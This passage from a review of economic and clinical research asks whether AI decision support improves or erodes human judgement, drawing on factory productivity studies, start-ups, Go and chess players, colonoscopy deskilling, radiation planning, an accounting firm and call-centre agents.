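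Selection could easily produce a gap of that size, as the example of well-run firms shows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared plants with similar management practices, equipment and staff. They also used government rules that had forced some plants to collect data, which made those plants more likely to adopt forecasting for reasons other than good management. Finally, they found that sales rose only after plants had adopted forecasting. Together these checks make a causal effect fairly likely. But few plants changed their habits between 2010 and 2015, so the evidence comes mainly from comparing different plants, not from tracking changes within the same plants.

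Nearly all of the gain went to plants that had at least one of three things:

- a large stock of computer equipment
- a well-educated workforce
- a production process designed for a steady, high-volume flow

Steady production makes forecasting easier because it generates a lot of data and each month is much like the last. A board's decisions are few and each is different, like orders at a workshop that makes one-off parts. The gains from forecasting in a bottling plant may therefore be weak evidence of how much forecasting would help a board decide whether to enter a new country.

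In a later version of the same survey, from 2021, plants that used more predictive analytics were no more productive than others once the researchers had accounted for other differences. The gain may have faded as rivals caught up, or the newer study may have better separated the effect of predictive analytics from that of other technology.

### Productivity that falls before it rises

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used that later survey in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* to study AI that learns from data, as distinct from ordinary statistical forecasting. Factories used this AI for tasks such as scheduling, quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. Some uses are decision support, while others, such as AI-enabled robots, automate the work itself. The data predate the spread of LLMs.

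They found what economists call a J-curve, in which performance dips before it climbs. Suppose a factory turns $100 of inputs into $100 of output and then installs an AI scheduling system. Staff spend time cleaning data. Managers keep extra half-finished goods in case the new schedule fails, and some orders go out late. The factory now gets $97 of output from $105 of inputs, so its productivity has fallen by about 8%. Two years later the spare stock is gone, people know how to use the system, and $100 of inputs yields $106 of output.

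The measured changes were smaller than in this example. McElheran and colleagues followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012, when they assume almost nobody used AI, to 2017. They compared each firm with its own past, which removes any advantage that a well-run firm had all along. Productivity fell by about 2% for each standard deviation of AI use. From 2017 to 2021, the surviving firms that had used more AI grew faster, but their sales per worker rose by only about 0.3% more for each standard deviation. The two measures of productivity differ slightly, but the average firm had recovered roughly less than a fifth of its loss after four years, so the data support the initial dip much better than the later climb.

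The average effect also varied with firm age. The estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that a five-year-old firm gained about 3% for each standard deviation of AI use, while a 50-year-old firm lost about 4%. The break-even age was around 13.

Reorganisation is one explanation for the dip. McElheran and colleagues found that AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, install more robots and employ fewer people. Plants more than 25 years old also dropped management routines that had worked well. Fewer of their frontline workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. The researchers attribute roughly half of the older plants' losses to dropping these routines. This may be the study's most worrying result for organisational learning, because the plants had used the routines to find out what their workers knew. Balasubramanian and colleagues had warned that software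 could have this effect.

The size of these losses is less certain than their direction. They come from comparing plants whose managers did and did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. McElheran and colleagues assume that this barrier affects productivity only through the use of AI. Plants without it used 0.08 standard deviations more AI and had about 6% lower output per worker. The researchers therefore attribute the whole difference to AI and multiply it by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation, which also multiplies any small unrelated difference between the plants. The resulting headline figure is a 44% productivity loss, which they say applies only to a small group of marginal adopters and not to the typical factory.

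Struggling plants may also have been more likely to adopt AI. Plants with lower output per worker in 2019 tended, if anything, to use more AI in 2021. This could make AI look more harmful than it was, which is the opposite of the usual worry that better-run firms adopt AI and make it look more helpful.

Learning could explain the later climb. As people gain experience with a system, they find out which of its forecasts to trust, and the system gets more data. But a similar pattern could appear if struggling firms closed and dropped out of the data. Suppose half of the adopters grow by 10% after the dip and half shrink by 10%. If most of the shrinking firms close, the survivors will show healthy growth even though the average across all adopters was zero. This would bias a comparison with non-adopters if AI made closure more likely, or if the adopters that closed were weaker than the non-adopters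 that closed. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their growth estimates probably have some of this bias.

The study also drew on a 2018 survey that asked firms how important they considered 14 business strategies. Firms that put average emphasis on new markets and innovation lost about 2.5% of productivity for each standard deviation of AI use, while firms whose emphasis was one standard deviation above average lost about 1%. A firm's strategy therefore seems to influence how AI affects its productivity, but these data cannot show whether AI improves the strategy.

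### Start-ups since ChatGPT

Panel evidence on generative AI is newer and covers a shorter period. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared American start-ups by how much of their work ChatGPT could in principle help with. They measured this before ChatGPT's release, so managers' quick adoption could not put a start-up in the more exposed group. Within two quarters of the release, the more exposed start-ups had cut staff, mainly junior employees and people who carried out others' plans. These start-ups also became more productive, grew faster and moved through funding rounds more quickly.

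However, a start-up can be exposed to generative AI without using it, and start-ups that do a lot of writing and programming differ from others in many ways. Rising interest rates also hit technology companies at about the same time. The results are better evidence that generative AI changed how start-ups work than that it improved their founders' judgement. The data also end too early to show whether the junior job cuts affect the supply of future strategists.

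Investors also began making smaller and more frequent investments. This could itself be an improvement in strategy. An investor who puts $200,000 into each of ten ventures and then backs the best two learns more before committing large sums than one who puts $2 million into a single venture at the start. But cheaper experiments would make this approach sensible even if nobody had become better at picking ventures.

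Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, find that firms built around AI have flatter hierarchies than comparable firms and similar valuations, which implies more value per employee. Valuations reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI as well as their opinion of a firm's strategy. The study also compares different kinds of firm rather than the same firm before and after adoption.

### What the studies measure

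| Study | Main outcomes | Closest measure of strategic choice |
|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues | Revenue and profit | Owners' descriptions of what they changed |
| *Mapping AI into Production* | Revenue, customers and uses of AI | Whether a venture abandoned its original idea (in the registered plan) |
| Babina and colleagues | Sales, employment and market value | Product innovation |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Sales from given inputs | None, though the survey covers management practices |
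| McElheran and colleagues | Productivity, profit and growth | Firms' ratings of 14 business strategies |
| Gupta and colleagues | Employment, productivity and growth | Speed through investment rounds |

The measures in the last column describe what a firm did or intended, not whether it had a better option. A venture that abandons its original idea may have recognised early that the idea would fail, or it may have given up too soon. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how every option turned out, as in the start-up prediction tournament.

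### Whether managers get better at overruling the software

Studies of overrides come closer to measuring judgement, because each override records a manager's decision to reject a machine's recommendation. Firms usually allow overrides because managers may know things that are not in the data. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether giving merchants at a car-parts retailer this discretion was worthwhile.

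*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* compares salespeople who sell to other firms with a model that sets prices automatically. The model earned more in most cases because it was consistent, but people did better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. Human judgement may therefore be valuable in strategy too, since most strategic decisions are uncommon. However, a salesperson who prices an unusual product has priced hundreds of ordinary ones and soon finds out whether the client will pay, while strategists may have less practice and slower feedback.

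The value of staff overrides also depends on what they are compared with. Columbia Business School describes a company whose local sales staff could adjust its list prices. Researchers calculated that optimising prices centrally for each market could have raised profit by up to 27% over what the staff achieved. Staff who can beat a crude list price may therefore add nothing to a good algorithm, and an override that was sensible when a firm first bought its software may be a mistake after an upgrade.

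There is little evidence on whether overrides improve with experience. Short trials may miss any improvement, because people take time to start using their discretion. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, store managers at a pharmacy chain did not start setting their own prices until two months after they got the authority. The follow-up in the Kenyan trial lasted at most two months.

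A firm could check its own records for improvement. Suppose a manager overrules the software 100 times in her first year and is right 45 times, then overrules it 40 times in her third year and is right 26 times. Her success rate has risen from 45% to 65%, which suggests that she has learned when to disagree. But if the supplier improved the software between those years, she would have fewer of its mistakes to catch, and her success rate could fall even if her judgement hadn't changed. To separate changes in her judgement from changes in the software, the firm would need to keep the old version and run it on the new cases. A retailer could collect enough price overrides for this comparison within a year or so, but a board makes too few acquisitions.

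## What chess and Go records show about learning from AI

Records of competitive chess and Go avoid the problems that make firms' override records unreliable. Researchers can score a move from 1980 and a move from 2020 with the same program, so they can tell better play from better software. Players make thousands of decisions, and professional Go players may not consult a program during a match. Match records therefore show decades of unaided play, from before and after programs overtook people.

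Chess and Go only partly resemble organisational strategy. A player has to anticipate a rival's replies, cannot take a move back, and may not find out for a hundred moves whether an early choice was sound. But the rules are fixed, and both players see the whole board and agree on what counts as winning.

### Better moves after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Leela, the first public program stronger than the best professionals, came out in February 2017.

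In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues scored more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the program KataGo to simulate 10,000 game patterns, then compared the player's chance of winning with the chance after the program's own choice. If the program's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move is three percentage points worse. Decision quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose quickly after AlphaGo's victory.

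The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. After AlphaGo, this novel move tended to come earlier and was less risky. The table gives average move quality on their index, with ordinary moves before AlphaGo set at zero.

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

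Players who explored by leaving the known path used to lose about 0.6 points compared with other moves, but later they lost only about 0.1.

Players probably learned general lessons from the program as well as memorising particular moves. Quality rose even among the roughly 60% of moves that did not match KataGo's first choice. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have reached a new sequence by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. None of these tests is perfect, since a move that differs from KataGo's choice may be one that the player memorised from another program.

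In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela was released, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 30%. Serious errors, which lowered the chance of winning by 10 points or more, became about a third less common.

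The players were established experts, so the result is good evidence that contact with a stronger machine does not necessarily erode skill. Players under 27 gained more than older ones, and their win rate against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. The weakest professionals gained slightly more than the best.

Young players' advantage was largest in the opening and shrank as the researchers included later moves. Choi and colleagues suggest that AI helps most there because uncertainty is greatest, which would be encouraging for strategy, since it is also full of uncertainty. But openings are also the easiest part to prepare at home because they recur from game to game, and a company board's hardest decisions rarely recur.

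Every professional could get the new programs at about the same time, so the study has no control group of players without access. The indirect evidence that professionals learned from AI is still fairly strong. Their play improved less in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower, than in China and South Korea. Professional play didn't improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the professionals. Because play improved suddenly after 66 flat years, learning from AI is by far the most plausible explanation.

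### More new moves, less variety

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, examines variety in professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. It covers the first eight moves played in each corner, where Go has a stock of traditional patterns. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of play. After Leela's release, the top four's share rose as high as 37%. The new favourite, which had almost never appeared before, soon accounted for 18.7% of play on its own.

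A standard measure of concentration adds up the squared share, s, of every pattern:

H = Σs²

Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same concentration. H rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so professionals went from the equivalent of about 200 patterns to about 20.

This is compatible with the rise in novelty because players abandoned the old patterns together and moved to the same few new ones. A sequence across the whole board can also be new when every corner follows a popular pattern, if those patterns haven't been combined that way before.

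The strongest players converged most on the same corner patterns. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs recommend moves without explaining them, so it takes skill to work out how to follow up. Losing some of the variety probably did no harm, since the new patterns are better balanced between the two players. Players also spent less time on their corner patterns and more on later stages they could not prepare for. But Go players can use the same pattern without harming each other, unlike rival firms that choose the same market.

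AI looks less important in a much longer record of games. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He found that the variety of opening moves was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. The arrival of superhuman AI coincided with a moderate rise in variety and a short burst of change. His main measure covers only the first two moves, and eight combinations account for 90% of those, so it could easily miss convergence within the corners. Still, his data show that experts' play can become more alike without superhuman AI. The recent decline in variety accompanied a shift from many small groups of people playing one another to a few large ones.

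### Practice against a machine

Players used earlier chess computers as opponents rather than advisers. In *Training with AI* (2023), Gaessler and Piezunka followed about 20,000 tournament players from 1970 to 2000. Shops in Western Europe sold chess computers from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get them until 1989. Western players pulled ahead while only they had access, and the gap closed once Soviet players had access too.

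The average gain was about 11 points of Elo, the rating system for chess, which raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. That is small, but it is an average over everyone in a region, including people who never owned a computer. The evidence that individual moves improved is weaker than the evidence for ratings, because the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

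Chess computers seem to have helped players by making practice partners easier to find. Players gained more where there were few chess events, and the benefit went mainly to players weaker than the best computer on sale. However, players with access to computers were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. The computers played consistently, so their owners got little practice at spotting and punishing careless mistakes.

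Gaessler and Piezunka compare this training to war games in which consultants play a company's competitors. An AI system could play a rival far more often and at far lower cost. But the hypothetical grocery team might be slow to take advantage of a real rival's panic if it had rehearsed a price cut only against a machine that always responds sensibly. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI can improve human performance* therefore recommends combining AI training with human partners and real practice.

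### When study is optional

Professionals study because their living depends on it. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) examined what happens when study is optional. It followed 52,000 players on Lichess, a free chess website, through up to 50 games each against software opponents. After a game, a player could ask Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to grade every move and show better alternatives.

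Players asked for this feedback after 21% of their wins and 11% of their losses. Stronger players were more willing to review their losses. In a simple comparison, people played better after feedback on losses and worse after feedback on wins. An early abstract, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, presented these differences as effects of the feedback. In the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers correct for motivation, because motivated players both study their losses and improve in other ways. The average benefit disappears after this correction.

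The correction needs a variable that affects how much players use the feedback but is unrelated to how keen they are. One of the two variables the researchers chose, whether a player had ever used the feature before, is questionable because keen players probably discover it sooner. The average player also analysed only 1.2 games, and playing 50 games took 53 days on average. The study is good evidence that offering people excellent feedback does little by itself, but much weaker evidence about sustained study of the kind Go professionals do.

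The Lichess data also suggest that AI feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players, since each use was associated with a larger improvement among strong players, though this association includes the effect of motivation. In professional Go and with the early chess computers, by contrast, weaker players gained at least as much as stronger ones. A likely reason is that even weak professionals work hard at the game, while many weak players on Lichess never reviewed their losses. If so, a firm that makes an AI tool optional should expect staff who were already improving to benefit most.

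Riedl and Bogert compared the variety of chess openings in the 15 days before and after 42 updates to the website. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after updates that involved the analysis feature and rose by 0.19 after the others. They identified the relevant updates by searching the release notes for the word "analysis", which is a rough method. They acknowledge that variety may have fallen partly because players dropped inferior openings.

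### Whether a board could learn the same way

A Go program shows within seconds how each move changed the chance of winning. Because it grades moves rather than results, a player can discover that a lost game contained good moves. The average professional in the 2015 to 2019 data made about 600 opening moves, all of which a program could grade. A company's board sees the result of a merger years later, when it also reflects luck, and never gets a grade for the decision itself. An LLM can criticise the merger plan in seconds, but no program can identify the best decision, so nobody can be sure the criticism is right.

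Grades also depend on stable rules and a single goal. In the early 1950s, giving the second player bonus points became standard in Go, which changed what counted as good play. According to Beheim, the second player could then play less aggressively, while the first player had to play less defensively. Companies face new laws, technologies and competitors all the time, and their directors may disagree about whether to pursue growth or dividends. A planning staff could get feedback similar to a Go player's on recurring demand forecasts, but not on whether to leave an industry.

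Professionals also decide first and consult the program afterwards, whereas decision support usually gives advice before anyone has decided. The order probably matters, since the chess club players described earlier came to overuse help that was available during play. A planning team that copied the professionals would have to commit to a choice before consulting the AI, then review the team's failures. Lichess players tended to avoid studying their defeats even though little more than pride was at stake, and a manager whose career is threatened by a failed acquisition has much stronger reasons to avoid studying it. Reviewing decisions with an AI may also reduce discussion among colleagues, which helps spread knowledge within a firm. Shin Jin-seo, who was ranked first in the world in 2020, said that replaying games with other players had become "almost meaningless" once programs could do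 the grading.

The ban on assistance gives Go players a reason to remember what they learn. Firms face no such ban, and a firm that wants the best decision today has little reason to impose one. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same chess players in conventional tournaments and in tournaments that allowed AI, and found that adopting AI made traditional human capabilities obsolete.

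Professional Go players and executives differ more in what they are paid for than in how much they are paid. The Go player Shin Jin-seo won $920,754 in 2020 by playing well without AI help. Executives can earn far more, but their pay depends on company results, which reflect luck and the quality of the AI as well as their own judgement. They benefit from performing well with AI, but get almost no direct reward for learning from it.

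Finally, Go and chess players learned from machines that played better than they did, and by the time of Leela they knew it. Company directors cannot be as sure that an AI is better than they are at strategy. LLMs outpredicted managers in the start-up tournament, but several advanced models did worse than MBA students at running a simulated battery company. A director who studies an AI's answers the way a Go professional studies a program's moves will also learn its mistakes, and may be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

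## Professional judgement in workplaces that adopted AI

Doctors, accountants and customer-service agents have now used AI long enough for researchers to study how they work without it. Their decisions are mostly operational, not strategic. A doctor decides whether a spot on a screen is a growth, and an agent decides how to reply to an annoyed customer. Each decision resembles thousands of earlier ones, and a mistake seldom changes the direction of the whole organisation. But unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, many of these people already had the skill before they used AI. In one case, a whole firm lost the ability to do part of its work.

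### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

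Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the AI was on some days and off others. They compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with AI-free examinations from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each clinic. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

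Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. But their own study has no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI, and critics have offered several other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the patients changed. Those examined after the AI arrived were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. However, the clinics had not recorded why more than a third of the patients were examined. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to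 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths whether or not they had used AI.

The results from the days with AI fit both accounts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations with the AI on, which is also below the 28.4% from before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues infer that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already weakened. In the terms of Wang and Baiocchi's method, the AI would add 2.9 points on the day but leave the clinics 3.1 points worse off than if they had never adopted it. But a change in patients or a heavier workload would also have lowered both figures. (After adjustment, the 3.1-point fall is not statistically significant.)

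A second problem is the small number of doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and chance could easily explain the men's drop. At the earlier rates, the group would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them patients of the five women. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, as expected from regression to the mean. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

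A further objection, from Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, seems weaker. They find real skill loss hard to square with the lack of a significant decline in the study's secondary measures. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.071). The detection rate fell by almost the same proportion, so this result is better described as a noisy measure of the same decline than as evidence against it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed level at about 0.06, but the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of roughly half to a rise of half. These measures can't settle whether skill was lost.

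In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign reading. Doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may put their effort into other tasks, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel or judging which growths matter. This is reasonable, but the study did not measure those tasks, so nobody knows whether the doctors got better at them. In a reply published alongside the letter, three of the study's researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials.

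### Attempts to find the effect again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication of the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori also worked on. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The AI raised the less experienced doctors' rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it, but had no measurable effect on the experienced doctors' rate. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced.

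*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, three years, at a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The researchers tracked detection in both kinds of room. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving, and the other doctors stayed level.

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
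|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On AI-free days, in the first months after adoption | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the AI was removed | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After the AI was removed | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

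The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is precise enough to make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. But it excludes growths under 5 millimetres, which are the ones that AI mostly helps doctors find, so it would not show a loss of skill at spotting those. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on some days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. That would reassure hospitals that stop using AI, but most organisations that adopt it intend to keep it.

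The results for the less experienced Norwegians are harder to interpret. The AI-free final phase came about two years after their first examination in the study, and they might have improved a good deal in that time without any AI. A flat result could therefore mean that using AI held back some of their learning. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The Japanese study has the same difficulty, since three years of ordinary practice might also have improved performance. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the Japanese findings, acknowledges that the research team included developers of the AI system.

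Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the Japanese results. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors detected more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suspect that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways that the matching missed. This is plausible, but such differences would also make their own reassuring comparison less secure.

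*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy research as a whole makes a short-term fall in unaided detection plausible but gives little support for a lasting one.

### A year with a cancer-planning tool

Planning radiation treatment is closer to strategy than spotting growths is, because planners have to compare several options, there is often no single right answer, and nobody can undo the treatment. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year in a North American hospital system that had begun to use an AI tool they call RadPlan, which proposes a radiation dose plan for clinicians to review and adjust. The 42 participants were cancer doctors, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who work out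 how to aim the radiation. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and ran 52 sessions in which people described their thinking as they worked.

The hospital's own figures showed that planning was 15% faster with RadPlan, its AI tool, and that the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. A senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but after months with RadPlan this happened less often. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even the imperfect ones.

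By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI during a workshop, it took them longer than it used to. This is weak evidence of deskilling, because the exercise was informal and no timings from before adoption were reported. The evidence of changed habits is stronger, because the researchers watched the dosimetrists settle for fewer alternatives. The hospital's figures would not have revealed this change. A company's planners could develop the same habit, bringing the board the AI's recommendation and one alternative for a new market when they used to bring four options.

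The participants also had incentives to describe their skills as endangered. Many saw AI as a threat to their jobs, and some said openly that they were collecting evidence that the hospital still needed them. One team used its records of the AI's mistakes to fend off a staff cut. They may still have been right about their own intuition, but managers should weigh their reports as carefully as executives' cheerful survey answers. The paper is also a little careless with its sources, attributing some quotations to physicists who are not in its list of participants.

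The hospital and its staff tried several safeguards during the year:

- The researchers added a panel to RadPlan showing what colleagues had done in similar cases, when and why. Clinicians said that seeing others overrule the AI made them less inclined to approve its plans automatically.
- One participant made at least one plan a week without AI.
- A physicist ran a weekly bet in which the team predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee.
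- One doctor set an alarm for himself: after three instant approvals in a row, he reviewed a case with the AI off.

The coffee bet may be the cleverest of these safeguards. It makes people commit to a judgement first, as the experiments on overreliance recommend, and it takes very little time. But people practise predicting the AI's answer rather than finding the best one, so a team could get very good at imitating the AI's mistakes. Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether any of the safeguards preserved people's skill at working without AI. They also developed a fuller programme with the staff, including monthly drills without AI and a list of tasks never to automate, but people tried it only on imagined scenarios in workshops.

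Most of the habits that kept people in practice were private. When a physicist argued for scheduled manual practice, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The models of skill loss predict this conflict between immediate savings and later losses.

### An accounting firm that forgot

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Tapani Rinta-Kahila, Esko Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that had relied for years on software that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as vehicles and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, it discovered that its accountants no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves, although they were still responsible for it.

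For example, the accountants would have needed to know how to record the sale of a van. Suppose a client buys one for $30,000 and spreads the cost evenly over five years, so the accounts show an expense of $6,000 a year. After two years, the accounts value the van at $18,000. If the client then sells it for $20,000, the accountant has to record a gain of $2,000 and stop the yearly charge. With the software, she only has to enter the purchase and the sale, which she can do correctly for years without remembering why the gain is $2,000.

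Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the firm's decline as a feedback loop:

1. The software works well, so the accountants rely on it more.
2. Reliance makes people complacent. The accountants stop questioning the software, and the firm sees no need to make sure that anyone could do without it.
3. Complacency weakens three habits: keeping track of what the software is doing, keeping up one's own competence, and checking the results.
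4. Without these habits, the accountants' knowledge fades.
5. Because they know less, they depend on the software even more, and the loop starts again.

The loop produces no warning sign, because clients still get correct accounts whether or not the firm's accountants understand them. In Caosun and Aral's model, whoever sets the level of AI use knows how much it reduces workers' skill, but in the accounting firm, workers and managers could both fail to notice any loss. A manager could interrupt the loop at the third step, for example by having each accountant work through a few assets by hand every quarter and explain any difference from the software's figures.

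Of the cases here, this is the closest to an organisation losing knowledge, because the firm's knowledge had moved from its people into a tool and the firm then got rid of the tool. But the evidence comes from one firm, and the researchers reconstructed most of the events afterwards. The software also applied fixed rules automatically, so it went further than AI decision support.

It is debatable whether a strategy team would suffer more or less. Its members argue about each decision, which should preserve some knowledge. But the firm could relearn the rules for depreciating a van from any accounting textbook, while the hypothetical grocery chain's planners would have no textbook to consult if they forgot why they distrust a certain kind of acquisition. They would also take longer to discover that they had forgotten.

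### When the AI went down in a call centre

By contrast, *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) found that customer-service agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, on average, with an AI assistant. The study covered more than 5,000 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a software company. The assistant, which was introduced gradually, suggested replies based on patterns in the conversations of the company's most effective agents, and agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work declined slightly.

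When the assistant went down, the agents still worked faster than they had before they first used it. If they had merely been copying its suggestions, they should have dropped back to their old speed or below it. The gains during outages were larger for agents who had used the assistant longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. Ordinary experience on the job would not easily explain the second pattern, so the agents had probably learned from the AI. Wang and Baiocchi would call this a positive skilling effect, in this case among workers whom nobody had told to study.

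The gains persisted, so heavy use of AI advice does not have to cause deskilling. This also contradicts the assumption in several of the models that AI use only takes practice away. An agent who reads a good reply from the assistant and sends it is getting practice, because she has a complete worked example and finds out within minutes whether it solved the customer's problem. By contrast, a box around a growth on a screen shows a doctor where to look but not how to search, and accounting software may give only the final figure.

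The evidence from the outages is limited. They were short, and the agents knew the assistant would soon be back, so they don't show what would happen after a year without it. The study mainly measured how quickly agents dealt with chats. Most of the learning was also among people who had a lot to learn from the company's best agents, whose methods the AI was passing on. A planning team has no similar store of proven answers, since even its most successful members may have been lucky. An AI system trained on their past proposals could spread mistakes as efficiently as good methods.

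The best agents in effect taught the assistant, but gained very little from it. If they start to accept its suggestions instead of working out better replies, the company will have fewer new methods to pass on. The same problem arises in March's simulation, where an organisation can learn only from members who know something it doesn't.

### Where the next experts come from

An organisation can also lose expertise if it stops training replacements, even if its current staff keep their skills. If AI can produce in an hour a forecast that used to take a junior analyst a month, the firm may no longer hire the analyst. That saves a salary, but the firm also stops training someone in the work.

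Suppose the grocery chain hires 20 analysts a year and one in ten eventually becomes a senior planner, which gives it two new senior planners a year. If it cuts its intake to eight, it will get fewer than one a year, but it will not notice the drop until the smaller groups reach that level, perhaps a decade later. It could hire experienced planners from its rivals instead, as long as those rivals have kept training people. But each firm has some reason to leave the training to others, because an analyst can take her skills to a competitor.

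The evidence for the first step of this argument, the fall in junior hiring, is fairly good. The start-ups that Gupta and colleagues studied cut mainly junior staff after ChatGPT appeared. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoumi (2025) found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, which uses CVs and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment held up. The adopters mostly slowed hiring rather than dismissing people. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoumi identified adopters by their advertisements for staff to build AI into the business, and such firms may have had other reasons to want fewer juniors.

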